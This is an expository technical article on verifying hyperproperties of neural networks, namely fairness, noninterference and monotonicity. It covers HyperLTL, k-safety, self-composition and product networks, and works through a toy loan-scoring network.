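# Hyperproperties of neural networks: fairness, noninterference and monotonicity

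## Properties of one run and properties of several runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement that concerns several runs of a system together. "No applicant scores above 0.4" is an ordinary property, because each score can be checked on its own. "Two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision" is a hyperproperty, because checking it requires comparing two decisions. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers needed to define precisely what it means for a program to keep a secret. People who verify neural networks have since applied it to fairness, robustness and monotonicity (the requirement that a score never falls when, say, income rises).

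Verifying a network means proving mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in some set, usually an infinite one. Testing can't prove this because it covers only the inputs someone tried. Most verification tools were built to check requirements on one run at a time.

### Networks, runs and specifications

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in verification research is ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each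 region.

A run, or execution, is one evaluation of the network on one input, including all intermediate values. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) represent a run as the list of values that enter and leave each layer. They point out that the input to a deterministic network determines the whole list, so "for all runs" and "for all inputs" are equivalent. This need not hold for programs in general, since they can loop forever or make random choices.

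A specification states what a network's runs must be like. The simplest form consists of an input set and an output set, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses it for ordinary properties. The network satisfies the property if it maps every input in the input set to an output in the output set. Any input in the input set that it maps to an output outside the output set is a counterexample.

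Consider a small network that scores loan applications. It has two inputs: an income x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a group marker s, which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output, the score f:

- h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(x + 0.2s − 0.9)
- f = h1 − 2·h2

The lender approves the loan when f is at least 0.15. This is a toy example, but readers can check everything about it by hand.

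One possible requirement is that every score lies between −0.1 and 0.4. For s = 0, the second neuron stays at zero until income x reaches 0.9. The score is therefore 0 up to x = 0.5, then rises as x − 0.5 to a peak of 0.4 at x = 0.9, then falls as 1.3 − x to 0.3 at x = 1. For s = 1, the second neuron switches on earlier, at x = 0.7, so the score peaks at 0.2 and then falls as 0.9 − x to −0.1. These two cases cover every input, so the network meets the requirement.

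### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that automates this work by taking a network and a specification and reporting that the property holds, that it fails, or that the verifier could not decide. A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, decides every case it accepts. These definitions vary slightly between papers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Boetius and Leue require only that a complete verifier terminate, since their definition of soundness already requires both "holds" and "fails" answers to be correct.

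The loan network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose the verifier tracks only the range of each neuron. Over the whole domain, h1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and h2 lies between 0 and 0.3, so f must lie between −0.6 and 0.5. These bounds are correct and prove that no score exceeds 0.5, but they don't prove the true limit of 0.4. A score of 0.5 would require an income of 1, to put h1 at its maximum, and an income of at most 0.9, to keep h2 at zero. The verifier can't rule this out because it doesn't track that both neurons read the same income. If it reported a violation of the 0.4 limit, it would raise what *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a false alarm, a counterexample that disappears when one feeds it to the actual network. The case analysis by hand avoided this problem by working out which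 neurons were on in each region.

Anyone can check a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the yearly contest for verification tools uses this. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide an input, and the organisers run the network on it.

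For proofs of this kind, soundness normally refers to the network as a function on real numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound in that sense and still be wrong about the deployed network, whose floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions.

### What only a pair of runs reveals

The loan network satisfies its limit on single scores, but four runs are enough to show two behaviors that a lender or regulator would probably object to.

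| Income x | Group s | h1 | h2 | Score f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | approve |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | approve |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | approve |

At an income of 0.8, the decision depends on the group. The scores of 0.3 and 0.1 are each within the permitted range, but they belong to applicants who differ only in s. The same problem occurs at every income above 0.75, because applicants with s = 1 get the loan only if their income is between 0.65 and 0.75, while applicants with s = 0 get it at any income from 0.65 up.

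The last two rows show a different fault. With s = 0, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as income rises from 0.9 to 1. The lender approves both applications, so a check on decisions alone would miss the fault in this group.

Two inputs form a violating pair if their outputs together break a requirement. The three requirements that matter most here differ in which pairs they compare. Individual fairness compares the outcomes of two similar individuals. Noninterference compares two runs that agree on the public inputs but may differ on the secret ones, and requires the same public output. Monotonicity compares two runs in which one chosen input increases and the others stay fixed. The pair at income 0.8 violates fairness if s is a protected attribute, and noninterference if s is secret and the score is public.

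### Trace properties, hyperproperties and k-safety

Clarkson and Schneider (2008) gave the distinction its general form in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set of its runs, which they call traces. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies it if the system's full set of runs is one of those sets. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which permits exactly the systems whose runs are all permitted by the trace property. Some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property. Their leading example is noninterference, where whether a run is acceptable depends on the system's other runs.

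The loan network gives a short proof that no trace property captures noninterference exactly. Let s be secret and x and f public, and suppose that some trace property P did capture it. The runs with s = 0 all have the same secret, so as a set they satisfy noninterference and must all lie in P. The same holds for the runs with s = 1. Every run of the network therefore lies in P, so the network satisfies P. But at x = 0.8 its score depends on s, so the network violates noninterference, which contradicts the assumption about P.

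The argument also holds if P only has to classify whole networks correctly, not half of a network's runs. Suppose we choose any run of the loan network, such as the one at x = 0.8 and s = 1, with hidden values 0.3 and 0.1 and score 0.1. We can build a second network of the same shape whose input weights are zero and whose constants produce those same hidden values for every input. Its output never changes, so it satisfies noninterference and all its runs lie in P, including the run we chose. Every run of the loan network therefore lies in P, which gives the same contradiction as before. A constant network is also monotone and perfectly fair, so the same argument shows that neither monotonicity nor fairness towards s is a trace property.

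A verifier can prove a trace property on the whole input domain by splitting the domain into pieces and proving the property on each piece. This method is invalid for noninterference. The loan network satisfies noninterference on the inputs with s = 0 and on those with s = 1, but violates it on the whole domain, because the violating pair has one input in each half. To divide the work, a verifier has to split the set of input pairs instead.

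Hyperproperties are a very wide class, and most verification methods need something narrower. An ordinary safety property says that some "bad thing" never happens, where the bad thing occurs within a finite part of a run and nothing later can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to several runs. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every system that violates it contains a bad thing made up of at most k finite runs, which no further runs can undo. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. The case k = 2 was already called 2-safety, a term from Terauchi and Aiken's work on comparing two runs of a program. All three requirements above are 2-safety, because two runs are enough to refute any one of them.

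The number k can be greater than 2. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across several runs. Demonstrating a violation can take k runs. For fairness towards an attribute with many values, two runs are enough. Boetius and Leue formalise it with one run for each value, but if those runs don't all get the same class, then two of them get different classes and already demonstrate the violation.

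Other requirements are not k-safety properties for any k. One example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down, however slow the runs seen so far. Requiring equal approval rates for two groups also seems to fall outside k-safety when incomes vary continuously, because no finite list of decisions determines the rates.

The theory of hyperproperties was developed for programs, but it fits feed-forward neural networks better than it fits most programs. The 2008 paper singles out "relational" hyperproperties, which treat a program as a single step from an input state to an output state, and a feed-forward network is such a step. These networks also avoid two complications. First, *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), the longer version of the paper, shows that the classic definition of noninterference fails to be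 a safety hyperproperty for a technical reason: it requires a deterministic system, and a few well-behaved runs can't rule out nondeterminism. Clarkson and Schneider fixed this by considering only deterministic systems, which feed-forward networks already are. Second, a program can leak a secret by hanging on some values of it, and no finite observation shows that a run will never end. This can't happen in a feed-forward network, which always finishes after its last layer.

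Clarkson and Schneider also proved that a k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of it run side by side. For two runs of a neural network, this means a product network, which consists of two copies with the same weights and linked inputs. Existing verifiers could therefore already handle pairs of runs in principle. But according to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifying properties for verifiers, could not express a property that applies the same network several times. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds this, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format. Logicians had more general notations well before that, including HyperLTL, which quantifies over named runs.

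### Local and global claims

Verifiers most often check local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input not change the network's classification. It counts as a trace property, even though it seems to compare two runs, because one side of the comparison is fixed in advance.

The lender approves the applicant with x = 0.8 and s = 0. If income may vary by 0.05 either way, the local claim is that every applicant with s = 0 and an income between 0.75 and 0.85 gets the loan. Each run in that range can be checked alone by testing whether its score reaches 0.15, and all of them pass, with scores from 0.25 to 0.35. Fukuda and colleagues distinguish local from global claims by the number of unknown inputs, which is one for a local claim and two for a global claim.

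Whether local robustness is strictly a trace property depends on where the reference answer comes from. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines it with the sample's correct class given beforehand, which makes it a trace property without qualification. Other definitions, including that of Fukuda and colleagues, use the class the network itself assigns to the reference input. Under these definitions, local robustness becomes a trace property only after someone has run the network once on the reference input to get that class.

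The same method works for monotonicity. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components and checks monotonicity for shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given point. In the loan network, one could fix the applicant at x = 0.9 and s = 0, whose score is 0.4, and require that nobody in that group with a higher income scores less than 0.4. The run at x = 1 alone violates this requirement. However, a local claim covers only the neighbourhood of one known input. Boetius and Leue object that such claims cover the input space only sparsely, while a network in use will very likely receive inputs that are not close to any in the data.

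A global claim covers the whole domain, so it has no reference answer to compare outputs against. Global robustness requires that any two nearby inputs get nearly the same output. The word "nearly" is needed because a network that must give nearby inputs exactly the same decision can't distinguish between applicants in the same group by income. For example, if any two applicants in the same group whose incomes differ by at most 0.05 had to get the same decision, the loan network would fail, since it refuses an income of 0.64 and approves one of 0.66. Any other network that approves some applicants in a group and refuses others would also fail, because incomes vary continuously and there has to be a boundary between refusal and approval somewhere.

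One way round this is to bound the change in the score rather than the decision, as Fukuda and colleagues do. The loan network passes that test within each group because its score never changes faster than income does, so incomes 0.05 apart give scores at most 0.05 apart. Boetius and Leue also formalise a variant with an extra output class for inputs that are too close to a boundary to count. Athavale and colleagues still compare decisions, but only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. They define confidence as the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. The loan network has no probabilities, but we can use the distance between the score and the threshold of 0.15 instead. If we call a decision confident when that distance is more than 0.05, then changing income by at most 0.05 within either group never reverses a confident decision. The pair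 at 0.64 and 0.66 no longer counts against the network, because neither decision is confident.

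## Writing requirements about several runs

Before a tool can check a requirement on several runs, someone has to write it in a notation with an exact meaning. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, the usual notation for systems that run over time. Requirements on feed-forward networks use only a small part of it.

### HyperLTL

HyperLTL extends linear temporal logic (LTL), an older language that describes a single run step by step. LTL formulas combine simple facts about a step, such as "the alarm is on", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators:

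- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.

HyperLTL adds names for runs. A formula begins with quantifiers, each either ∀π ("for every run π") or ∃π ("there is a run π"), followed by a temporal formula with no further quantifiers. Every fact in the temporal formula is labeled with the name of a run, so alarm_π1 and alarm_π2 are different facts. Time advances on all the named runs together, so step 5 of one run coincides with step 5 of the others.

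The names are needed because quantifiers alone don't let a formula compare runs. An older logic called CTL* also quantifies over runs, but Clarkson and colleagues show that a second quantifier there takes the first run out of scope. The rest of the formula then applies only to the second run, so it can't compare the two.

Observational determinism, a form of noninterference for systems that run over time, looks like this in HyperLTL, where "in" and "out" are the public inputs and outputs:

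∀π1 ∀π2. (in_π1 = in_π2) → G (out_π1 = out_π2)

In words, any two runs whose public inputs agree at the first step must have public outputs that agree at every step. A program that copies a secret into a public variable violates this requirement. A program that only counts a secret number down to zero satisfies it, although anyone who timed the program could work out the number.

For monotonicity, suppose that the lender rescores every customer each month, using a network that takes earlier months into account. With x for income, s for group and f for score, as before, the requirement is:

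∀π1 ∀π2. G (x_π1 ≤ x_π2 ∧ s_π1 = s_π2) → G (f_π1 ≤ f_π2)

This means that for any two customer histories with the same group, if the second income is at least as high as the first in every month, the second score is never lower than the first. The 2014 version of the language has only true-or-false facts, so a user would have to encode these numbers in bits. Some newer tools accept comparisons between runs directly.

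### One step is enough for a feed-forward network

Since a feed-forward network goes from input to output in a single step, "at every step" means the same as "at that step" for requirements on inputs and outputs. We can therefore delete the temporal operators and replace each run by its input. For the original loan network, the two requirements become:

- Observational determinism: for all (x, s) and (x′, s′), if x = x′ then f(x, s) = f(x′, s′).
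- Monotonicity: for all (x, s) and (x′, s′), if x ≤ x′ and s = s′ then f(x, s) ≤ f(x′, s′).

The network fails both, as the violating pairs found earlier show.

A query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* asks whether some choice of inputs makes every assertion true, so the user writes the negation of the requirement. To check monotonicity, the user declares the network f and a second network marked "equal-to f", then asserts x ≤ x′, s = s′ and f(x, s) > f(x′, s′). Any solution the solver finds is a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is monotone.

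### "For all pairs" and "for every run there exists another"

Both formulas above begin with ∀∀. Other requirements mix the quantifiers, and the standard example is generalized noninterference. It suits systems whose public outputs may vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the secret, such as random choices:

∀π1 ∀π2 ∃π3. G (secret_π1 = secret_π3) ∧ G (public_π2 = public_π3)

Here "secret" covers the secret inputs and "public" covers the public inputs and outputs. The requirement is that for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. Someone who sees only the public values therefore can't rule out any secret inputs that the system allows.

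Suppose s is secret and an observer of the loan network sees the score but not the income. Income then serves as the random choice. Generalized noninterference requires every score that occurs in one group to occur in the other. The network violates this requirement because scores run from 0 to 0.4 for s = 0 and from −0.1 to 0.2 for s = 1, so an observer who sees a score of 0.3 knows that s is 0.

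If the observer also sees the income, the existential quantifier is unnecessary. The third run must have the secret s of the first run and the income x′ of the second, and only one run of the network has those inputs. Its score must match the second run's, so f(x′, s) = f(x′, s′), which is ordinary noninterference. For a feed-forward network that accepts every combination of inputs, the more complicated requirement therefore differs from ordinary noninterference only if some input is neither secret nor public.

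A violating pair is enough to refute monotonicity. To refute generalized noninterference, one has to find an applicant with, for example, s = 0 and a score of 0.3, and also prove that no applicant with s = 1 gets that score at any possible income. Clarkson and colleagues class generalized noninterference as a liveness hyperproperty, which means that no finite collection of runs can refute it, since further runs might supply the missing partners. It is therefore not k-safety for any k. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can't express it either, because its negation is that some run has no partner, and stating that requires a universal quantifier, which the query language lacks.

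A "there exists" claim is easier to prove with a rule for finding the partner. Logicians call such a rule a Skolem function. For example, a weaker requirement is that every applicant with s = 1 and a score of at least 0 has a partner with s = 0 and the same score. The rule x′ = 0.5 + f(x, 1) works because the score is between 0 and 0.2, so x′ is between 0.5 and 0.7, where the score for s = 0 is x′ − 0.5. This leaves only a claim about every x to prove.

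### What alternation costs

Model checkers can automatically decide whether a finite-state system satisfies a HyperLTL formula. If the quantifiers are all ∀ or all ∃, this is not much harder than checking an ordinary property. For a ∀∀ formula, the model checker negates the temporal part and searches for two runs that satisfy the negation. Clarkson and colleagues show that, for a fixed formula of this kind, the memory needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

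The cost rises when ∀ and ∃ alternate. Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, describes the standard algorithm, which for ∀π1 ∃π2 works as follows:

1. Translate the temporal part into an automaton, a simple machine that reads both runs step by step and accepts the pairs that meet the requirement.
2. Combine the automaton with the system and drop π2. The result accepts exactly those runs π1 that have a partner.
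3. Build the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the runs without a partner, and check whether the system has any such run.

The third step takes the most computation because the complement can be exponentially larger than the original automaton. A ∀∀ formula avoids this step, since negating a short formula at the start takes almost no computation. For generalized noninterference, the general bound on memory is polynomial in the number of states instead of logarithmic. A second quantifier alternation makes the bound exponential, and each further alternation adds another exponential.

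The prototype from 2014 checked systems of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds but could not handle 1,000. Pacheco's OmegaHyper, released in November 2026, improves on the leading complete tool, AutoHyper, on a set of 120 benchmarks, in some cases by orders of magnitude. One benchmark is a small program with a three-bit PIN, and the requirement is that for every run there is another with a different PIN and the same public result. One version of the program violates this because the result 010 occurs only with the PIN 001. That version has 9,342 states if all are listed, and OmegaHyper cuts this to 731 by not enumerating variables that never change or that the system chooses afresh at each step. Bounded tools, which look only at runs up to a maximum length, can handle larger systems when a short counterexample exists, but in general they can't prove that a requirement holds. All these figures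 are far below the size of a neural network, where a single 32-bit input has about four billion possible values.

An approach that needs less computation treats a ∀∃ formula as a game, as Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) explain in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*. A refuter builds π1 one step at a time, and a defender answers each step by extending π2. If the defender has a winning strategy, the formula is true, and the strategy is a certificate that others can check. The defender may lose even when the formula is true, because a move can depend only on what has happened so far. Suppose that a system can freely switch a light on or off at every step, and that π2 must correctly predict the next state of π1's light infinitely often. Such a π2 always exists, since π1 shifted by one step meets the requirement. But in the game the defender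 has to predict the next state before the refuter chooses it, so the refuter can always choose the opposite. Adding a "prophecy", a truthful hint about the refuter's next step, lets the defender win.

The same game produces false proofs when the quantifiers are reversed. An ∃∀ formula requires one π1 that works against every π2, but a defender who watches π2 grow can adapt π1 to it. Beutner and Finkbeiner fix this by hiding from each player the runs that come later in the formula. They prove that the resulting game is sound for any sequence of quantifiers, and that for ∃∀ formulas the defender wins exactly when the formula is true. Since the negation of a ∀∃ formula is an ∃∀ formula, the game can decide whether any formula with a single alternation is true. However, games with hidden information are harder to solve.

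HyperLTL's shared clock can also cause problems when runs produce the same outputs at different times. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a program whose two branches output the same values, but one is a step later because of an extra assignment. HyperLTL's version of observational determinism rejects the program, even though the order of its outputs leaks nothing. Asynchronous HyperLTL lets runs pause so that their outputs line up, but no algorithm can check it in general. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) shows that checking it is as hard as deciding which statements of second-order arithmetic are true. Feed-forward networks don't have this problem, since each run has only one output to compare.

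### Controllers that act over time

Time matters again for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and for networks that control a robot or vehicle. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL to train such controllers with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

Their main example is a wildfire on a grid of nine cells. Three cells are burning, two victims are waiting (one of them in a burning cell), and a firefighter and a medic start in the same corner. The formula has the form ∀τ1 ∃τ2, where τ1 is the firefighter's path and τ2 the medic's. It demands that:

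- the firefighter eventually reaches every burning cell;
- the medic eventually reaches both victims;
- the two always stay less than three cells apart;
- the medic stays out of each burning cell until the firefighter has been there.

The last requirement uses the "until" operator across two runs. The formula is false over the set of all paths a firefighter could follow, because a firefighter who stands still puts out no fires. HypRL instead searches for policies, or rules for choosing actions, whose paths are as likely as possible to satisfy the formula.

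The method first replaces "there exists a path for the medic" with a Skolem function, which maps the firefighter's path to a path for the medic. A neural network learns this function. The method then converts the formula into a number that measures how well a pair of paths satisfies it. "The distance is less than 3" becomes 3 minus the distance. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, "always" a minimum over time, and "eventually" a maximum over time. A standard learning algorithm uses this number as its reward. Hsu and colleagues derived these reward functions from the formulas by hand.

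On the nine-cell grid, the standard algorithm PPO with a hand-designed reward took 33 steps on average to put out the fires and 787 to reach the victims. With HypRL's reward, it took 19 and 144 steps, respectively. On a grid of 25 cells, PPO alone failed to reach the victims within 10,000 steps, while the HypRL version needed about 8,058.

Another experiment tests safety more directly by having two agents reach their goals on four maps without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared the algorithm CQ-learning on its own, with a shield (a separate component that blocks unsafe actions), and with HypRL. The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

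| Map | CQ-learning alone | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.58 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.46 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.90 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 11.99 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.50 steps, 0 collisions | 12.48 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.28 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.46 steps, 0 collisions | 23.20 steps, 0 collisions |

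HypRL gave the shortest routes on three maps, but collisions remained on two, where they were more frequent than with CQ-learning alone. Results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. The formula forbids collisions, but training only makes them less likely. Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the rewritten formula is also optimal for the original one, but nothing guarantees that training finds an optimal policy, or that an optimal policy never collides. Anyone who needs certainty still has to verify the finished controller or keep a shield around it.

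HypRL also assumes that the controllers can observe the whole environment. *HyPOLE* (2026) extends the use of HyperLTL formulas in training to groups of agents that each see only part of the environment.

### Specifications made of networks

Boetius and Leue also turn a requirement into a number, but they use it for proof. Their specification consists of two auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. A generator takes any point in a box, where each coordinate has a fixed lower and upper limit, and outputs the inputs to compare. A satisfaction network takes those inputs and the tested network's outputs, and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when the requirement holds for them.

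For monotonicity in the loan network, the box contains two incomes a and b between 0 and 1, in either order. Since s is 0 or 1 and nothing in between, we fix it and do the check once for each group. The generator has to put the incomes in order, and one ReLU is enough for that:

- r = ReLU(a − b)
- lower income: min(a, b) = a − r
- higher income: max(a, b) = b + r

If a is larger than b, then r is the difference and the two incomes swap places. Otherwise r is zero and they stay as they are. The generator outputs the applicants (a − r, s) and (b + r, s), and the satisfaction network subtracts the first applicant's score from the second's:

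g = f(b + r, s) − f(a − r, s)

For a = 1, b = 0.9 and s = 0, r is 0.1, so the ordered incomes are 0.9 and 1. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.3, and g is −0.1, which shows the violation. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 in the same group, r is 0, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3, and g is 0.2.

Both applicants must have the same s. Boetius and Leue's example, for an output that must never rise, constrains only the chosen input and lets all the others differ between the runs. This requirement is far stronger than ordinary monotonicity. With the same freedom here, two applicants with the same income but different values of s would need equal scores, because each has an income at least as high as the other's and so must score at least as high. Only a network whose score depends only on income could pass. Sharing the other inputs between the two runs avoids this and gives the verifier fewer variables to search over.

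Other requirements follow the same pattern. For global robustness, the generator takes an input and a small offset, adds them, and clips the sum to the domain. The satisfaction network then subtracts the largest change in any output from the permitted change. When a condition combines several comparisons, "and" becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum, as in HypRL, and ReLUs can compute both.

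Boetius and Leue join the generator, a copy of the tested network for each input, and the satisfaction network into one network. They prove that the tested network meets the requirement exactly when the joined network never outputs a negative number anywhere in the box. This is a property of a single run, so an existing verifier can check it if it accepts networks whose layers branch and rejoin. General-purpose verifiers can therefore check global requirements that have no specialised tool, and provide a baseline for comparison where such a tool exists. The formalism covers only "for all" requirements, but a user who knows a suitable Skolem function and can express it as a network could build it into the generator.

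The formalism doesn't make verification faster. The verifier has to analyse every copy of the tested network as well as the auxiliary parts, and Boetius and Leue expect specialised techniques to remain necessary. They report no experiments and leave evaluation to future work.

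## Self-composition: verifying two copies as one network

The joined network that Boetius and Leue give to a verifier contains one copy of the tested network for each run. Copying a system to compare its runs is an older idea from computer security, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk used in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004) to prove noninterference for programs.

Type systems were a common tool for this at the time. They label each variable as secret or public and reject any program that copies a secret into a public variable. Such rules also reject many harmless programs. For example, a simple type system rejects a program that copies a secret into a public variable and then overwrites that variable with zero, even though the final output reveals nothing. A similar rule for networks might forbid every chain of nonzero weights from a secret input to a public output, but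 it would also reject a network in which two such chains always cancel out.

Barthe and colleagues turned the two executions compared in noninterference into one. They copy a program P, rename every variable in the copy P′, and run P and then P′. If the public variables of P and P′ are equal at the start, they must be equal at the end. Tools for single runs can check this requirement on the combined program. A year later, the paper that introduced the term 2-safety extended the method to programs that may release some information on purpose. It also reported that the safety checkers of the time often failed on the combined program.

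### Building the product network

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, describe the construction for ReLU networks. Each layer of the product network has the original layer's weight matrix twice along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so no value can pass from one copy to the other. Suppose the lender requires that changing only the group s never changes the decision. For the loan network, the check has five steps:

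1. Copy the neurons. Next to h1, h2 and f, which read x and s, the product network has h1′, h2′ and f′, which read x′ and s′.
2. Share the weights. The copy computes the same function as the original: h1′ = ReLU(x′ − 0.5), h2′ = ReLU(x′ + 0.2s′ − 0.9) and f′ = h1′ − 2·h2′.
3. Link the inputs. The two applicants have the same income and belong to different groups, so x′ = x, s = 0 and s′ = 1.
4. Negate the requirement. In a violation, f is at least 0.15 and f′ is below 0.15, or the other way round.
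5. Ask a solver for a violating pair, meaning values that satisfy all these conditions.

One solution is x = 0.8, which gives the violating pair from the first section. The opposite case, in which only the applicant with s = 1 gets the loan, has no solution. Since h1 and h1′ are equal and h2′ is never smaller than h2, f′ is never larger than f. The solver can therefore prove that the network never favours applicants with s = 1.

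Khedr and Shoukry cover both cases with one extra output, the absolute difference between the two decisions. This output is 1 for a violating pair and 0 otherwise, and two ReLUs can compute it because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Khedr and Shoukry then run an existing complete verifier, PeregriNN, on the product network.

### What the second copy adds

The product network has twice as many inputs and ReLUs as the original, but linking the inputs leaves fewer of them free to vary. Of the loan product network's four inputs, only the income is still free after step 3.

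The extra ReLUs usually matter more. Each ReLU is either on or off, and a complete verifier may have to consider many combinations of these states, called activation patterns. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, and its product network has at most 4^n. For 50 ReLUs, the limit rises from about 10^15 to about 10^30.

These are worst cases. The loan network has four possible patterns but uses only three, because h2 is never on while h1 is off. Two unlinked copies use nine of the 16 possible patterns, and the links for the group-flip query cut this to four. A verifier that uses the links early therefore has much less work to do.

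Whether a solver can share bounds between the two copies depends partly on the input format. Before *VNN-LIB 2.0*, users merged both copies into one model file, which prevented this sharing and meant that the file they verified was not the file they deployed. The new "equal-to" declaration solves both problems by pointing to the same file twice. A verifier that bounds each copy separately still loses information about how close the two runs are, and later methods avoid this by tracking the difference directly.

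### Why exact global robustness fails

Self-composition can check almost any requirement on pairs of inputs, including ones that no useful classifier can meet. For example, exact global robustness requires any two inputs at most ε apart to get the same class. Any boundary between classes violates this requirement (see the first section), so only a constant classifier satisfies it on a connected domain such as a box.

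The argument needs an unbroken path, but the group marker s is always 0 or 1, so no series of small steps leads from one group to the other. A network that approved everyone with s = 0 and refused everyone with s = 1 would therefore satisfy the definition for every ε below 1, even though the definition rejects every lender that sets an income limit.

The first repair, bounding the change in the score, also constrains decisions. If no output can change by more than some amount between nearby inputs, a class that leads by more than twice that amount keeps its lead. The amount is hard to choose because raw scores have no natural scale. Multiplying the loan network's score and threshold by ten would leave every decision the same but make every change in score ten times larger.

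Boetius and Leue formalise an extra class that means "not robust here". A pair of inputs passes if either input gets that class or both get the same ordinary class. The loan network could use the extra class to refer scores between 0.12 and 0.18 to a human. With s = 0, it would then refuse incomes below 0.62 and approve incomes above 0.68, so no approved applicant would be within 0.05 of a refused one. Boetius and Leue suggest this definition where inputs may be pure noise, since the network can give these inputs the extra class. A network that gave every input the extra class would also pass, so users need to know how often the network assigns it.

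Partitioning the domain by categorical features, such as s, and comparing only inputs in the same part works less well. Khedr and Shoukry partition this way and measure fairness as the percentage of parts without a violating pair. Athavale and colleagues object that the predicted class could then change only when a categorical feature changes, and that the check misses violations between different parts. The boundary argument supports the first objection. If the numerical features vary continuously and may differ slightly between the two runs, a part passes only when everyone in it gets the same decision. This problem disappears when the numerical features must match exactly, as in the group-flip query, but such a query doesn't test robustness.

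Athavale and colleagues instead use the confidence threshold described earlier. They expect a good network to be unsure near its decision boundaries, so a change of class there shouldn't count as a violation.

### The confidence-based method of 2024

Their paper introduced the first automated verifier for this kind of requirement. For a confidence threshold κ and tolerances ε, the definition is:

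for all x and x′: if cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here "cond" relates the two inputs. For robustness, each numerical feature may differ by at most its own tolerance, and categorical features must match if their tolerance is below 1. For fairness, the sensitive features must differ and the others must stay within their tolerances. The same definition and tool therefore cover both properties.

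Athavale and colleagues build the product network and pass it to Marabou, a complete verifier based on the simplex method from linear programming. Marabou accepts linear constraints, ReLUs and maxima, but it can't directly express that two runs get different classes, so the method runs separate queries for each class. For class i, output i must be the largest in the first copy, with a value above κ, and must not be the largest in the second copy. If no query has a solution, no pair of inputs violates the property.

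Confidence is harder to encode. Classifiers usually compute it with softmax, which turns raw scores z1, …, zn into probabilities. The probability p_i of class i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all n classes. Marabou needs piecewise linear functions, so the method approximates softmax as follows:

1. Rewrite the probability as p_i = Sig(z_i − L). Here Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, and L is the logarithm of the sum of e^(z_j) over the other classes.
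2. Replace L with M, the largest of the other scores. Since L lies between M and M + log(n − 1), p_i is at least Sig(z_i − M − log(n − 1)) and at most Sig(z_i − M).
3. Replace the sigmoid curve with straight segments that stay within a distance δ of it. The implementation uses 35 segments, with δ set to 0.005.

(In the main text of the paper, the lower bound has a plus sign before log(n − 1). The proof in the appendix uses the minus sign, which is correct.)

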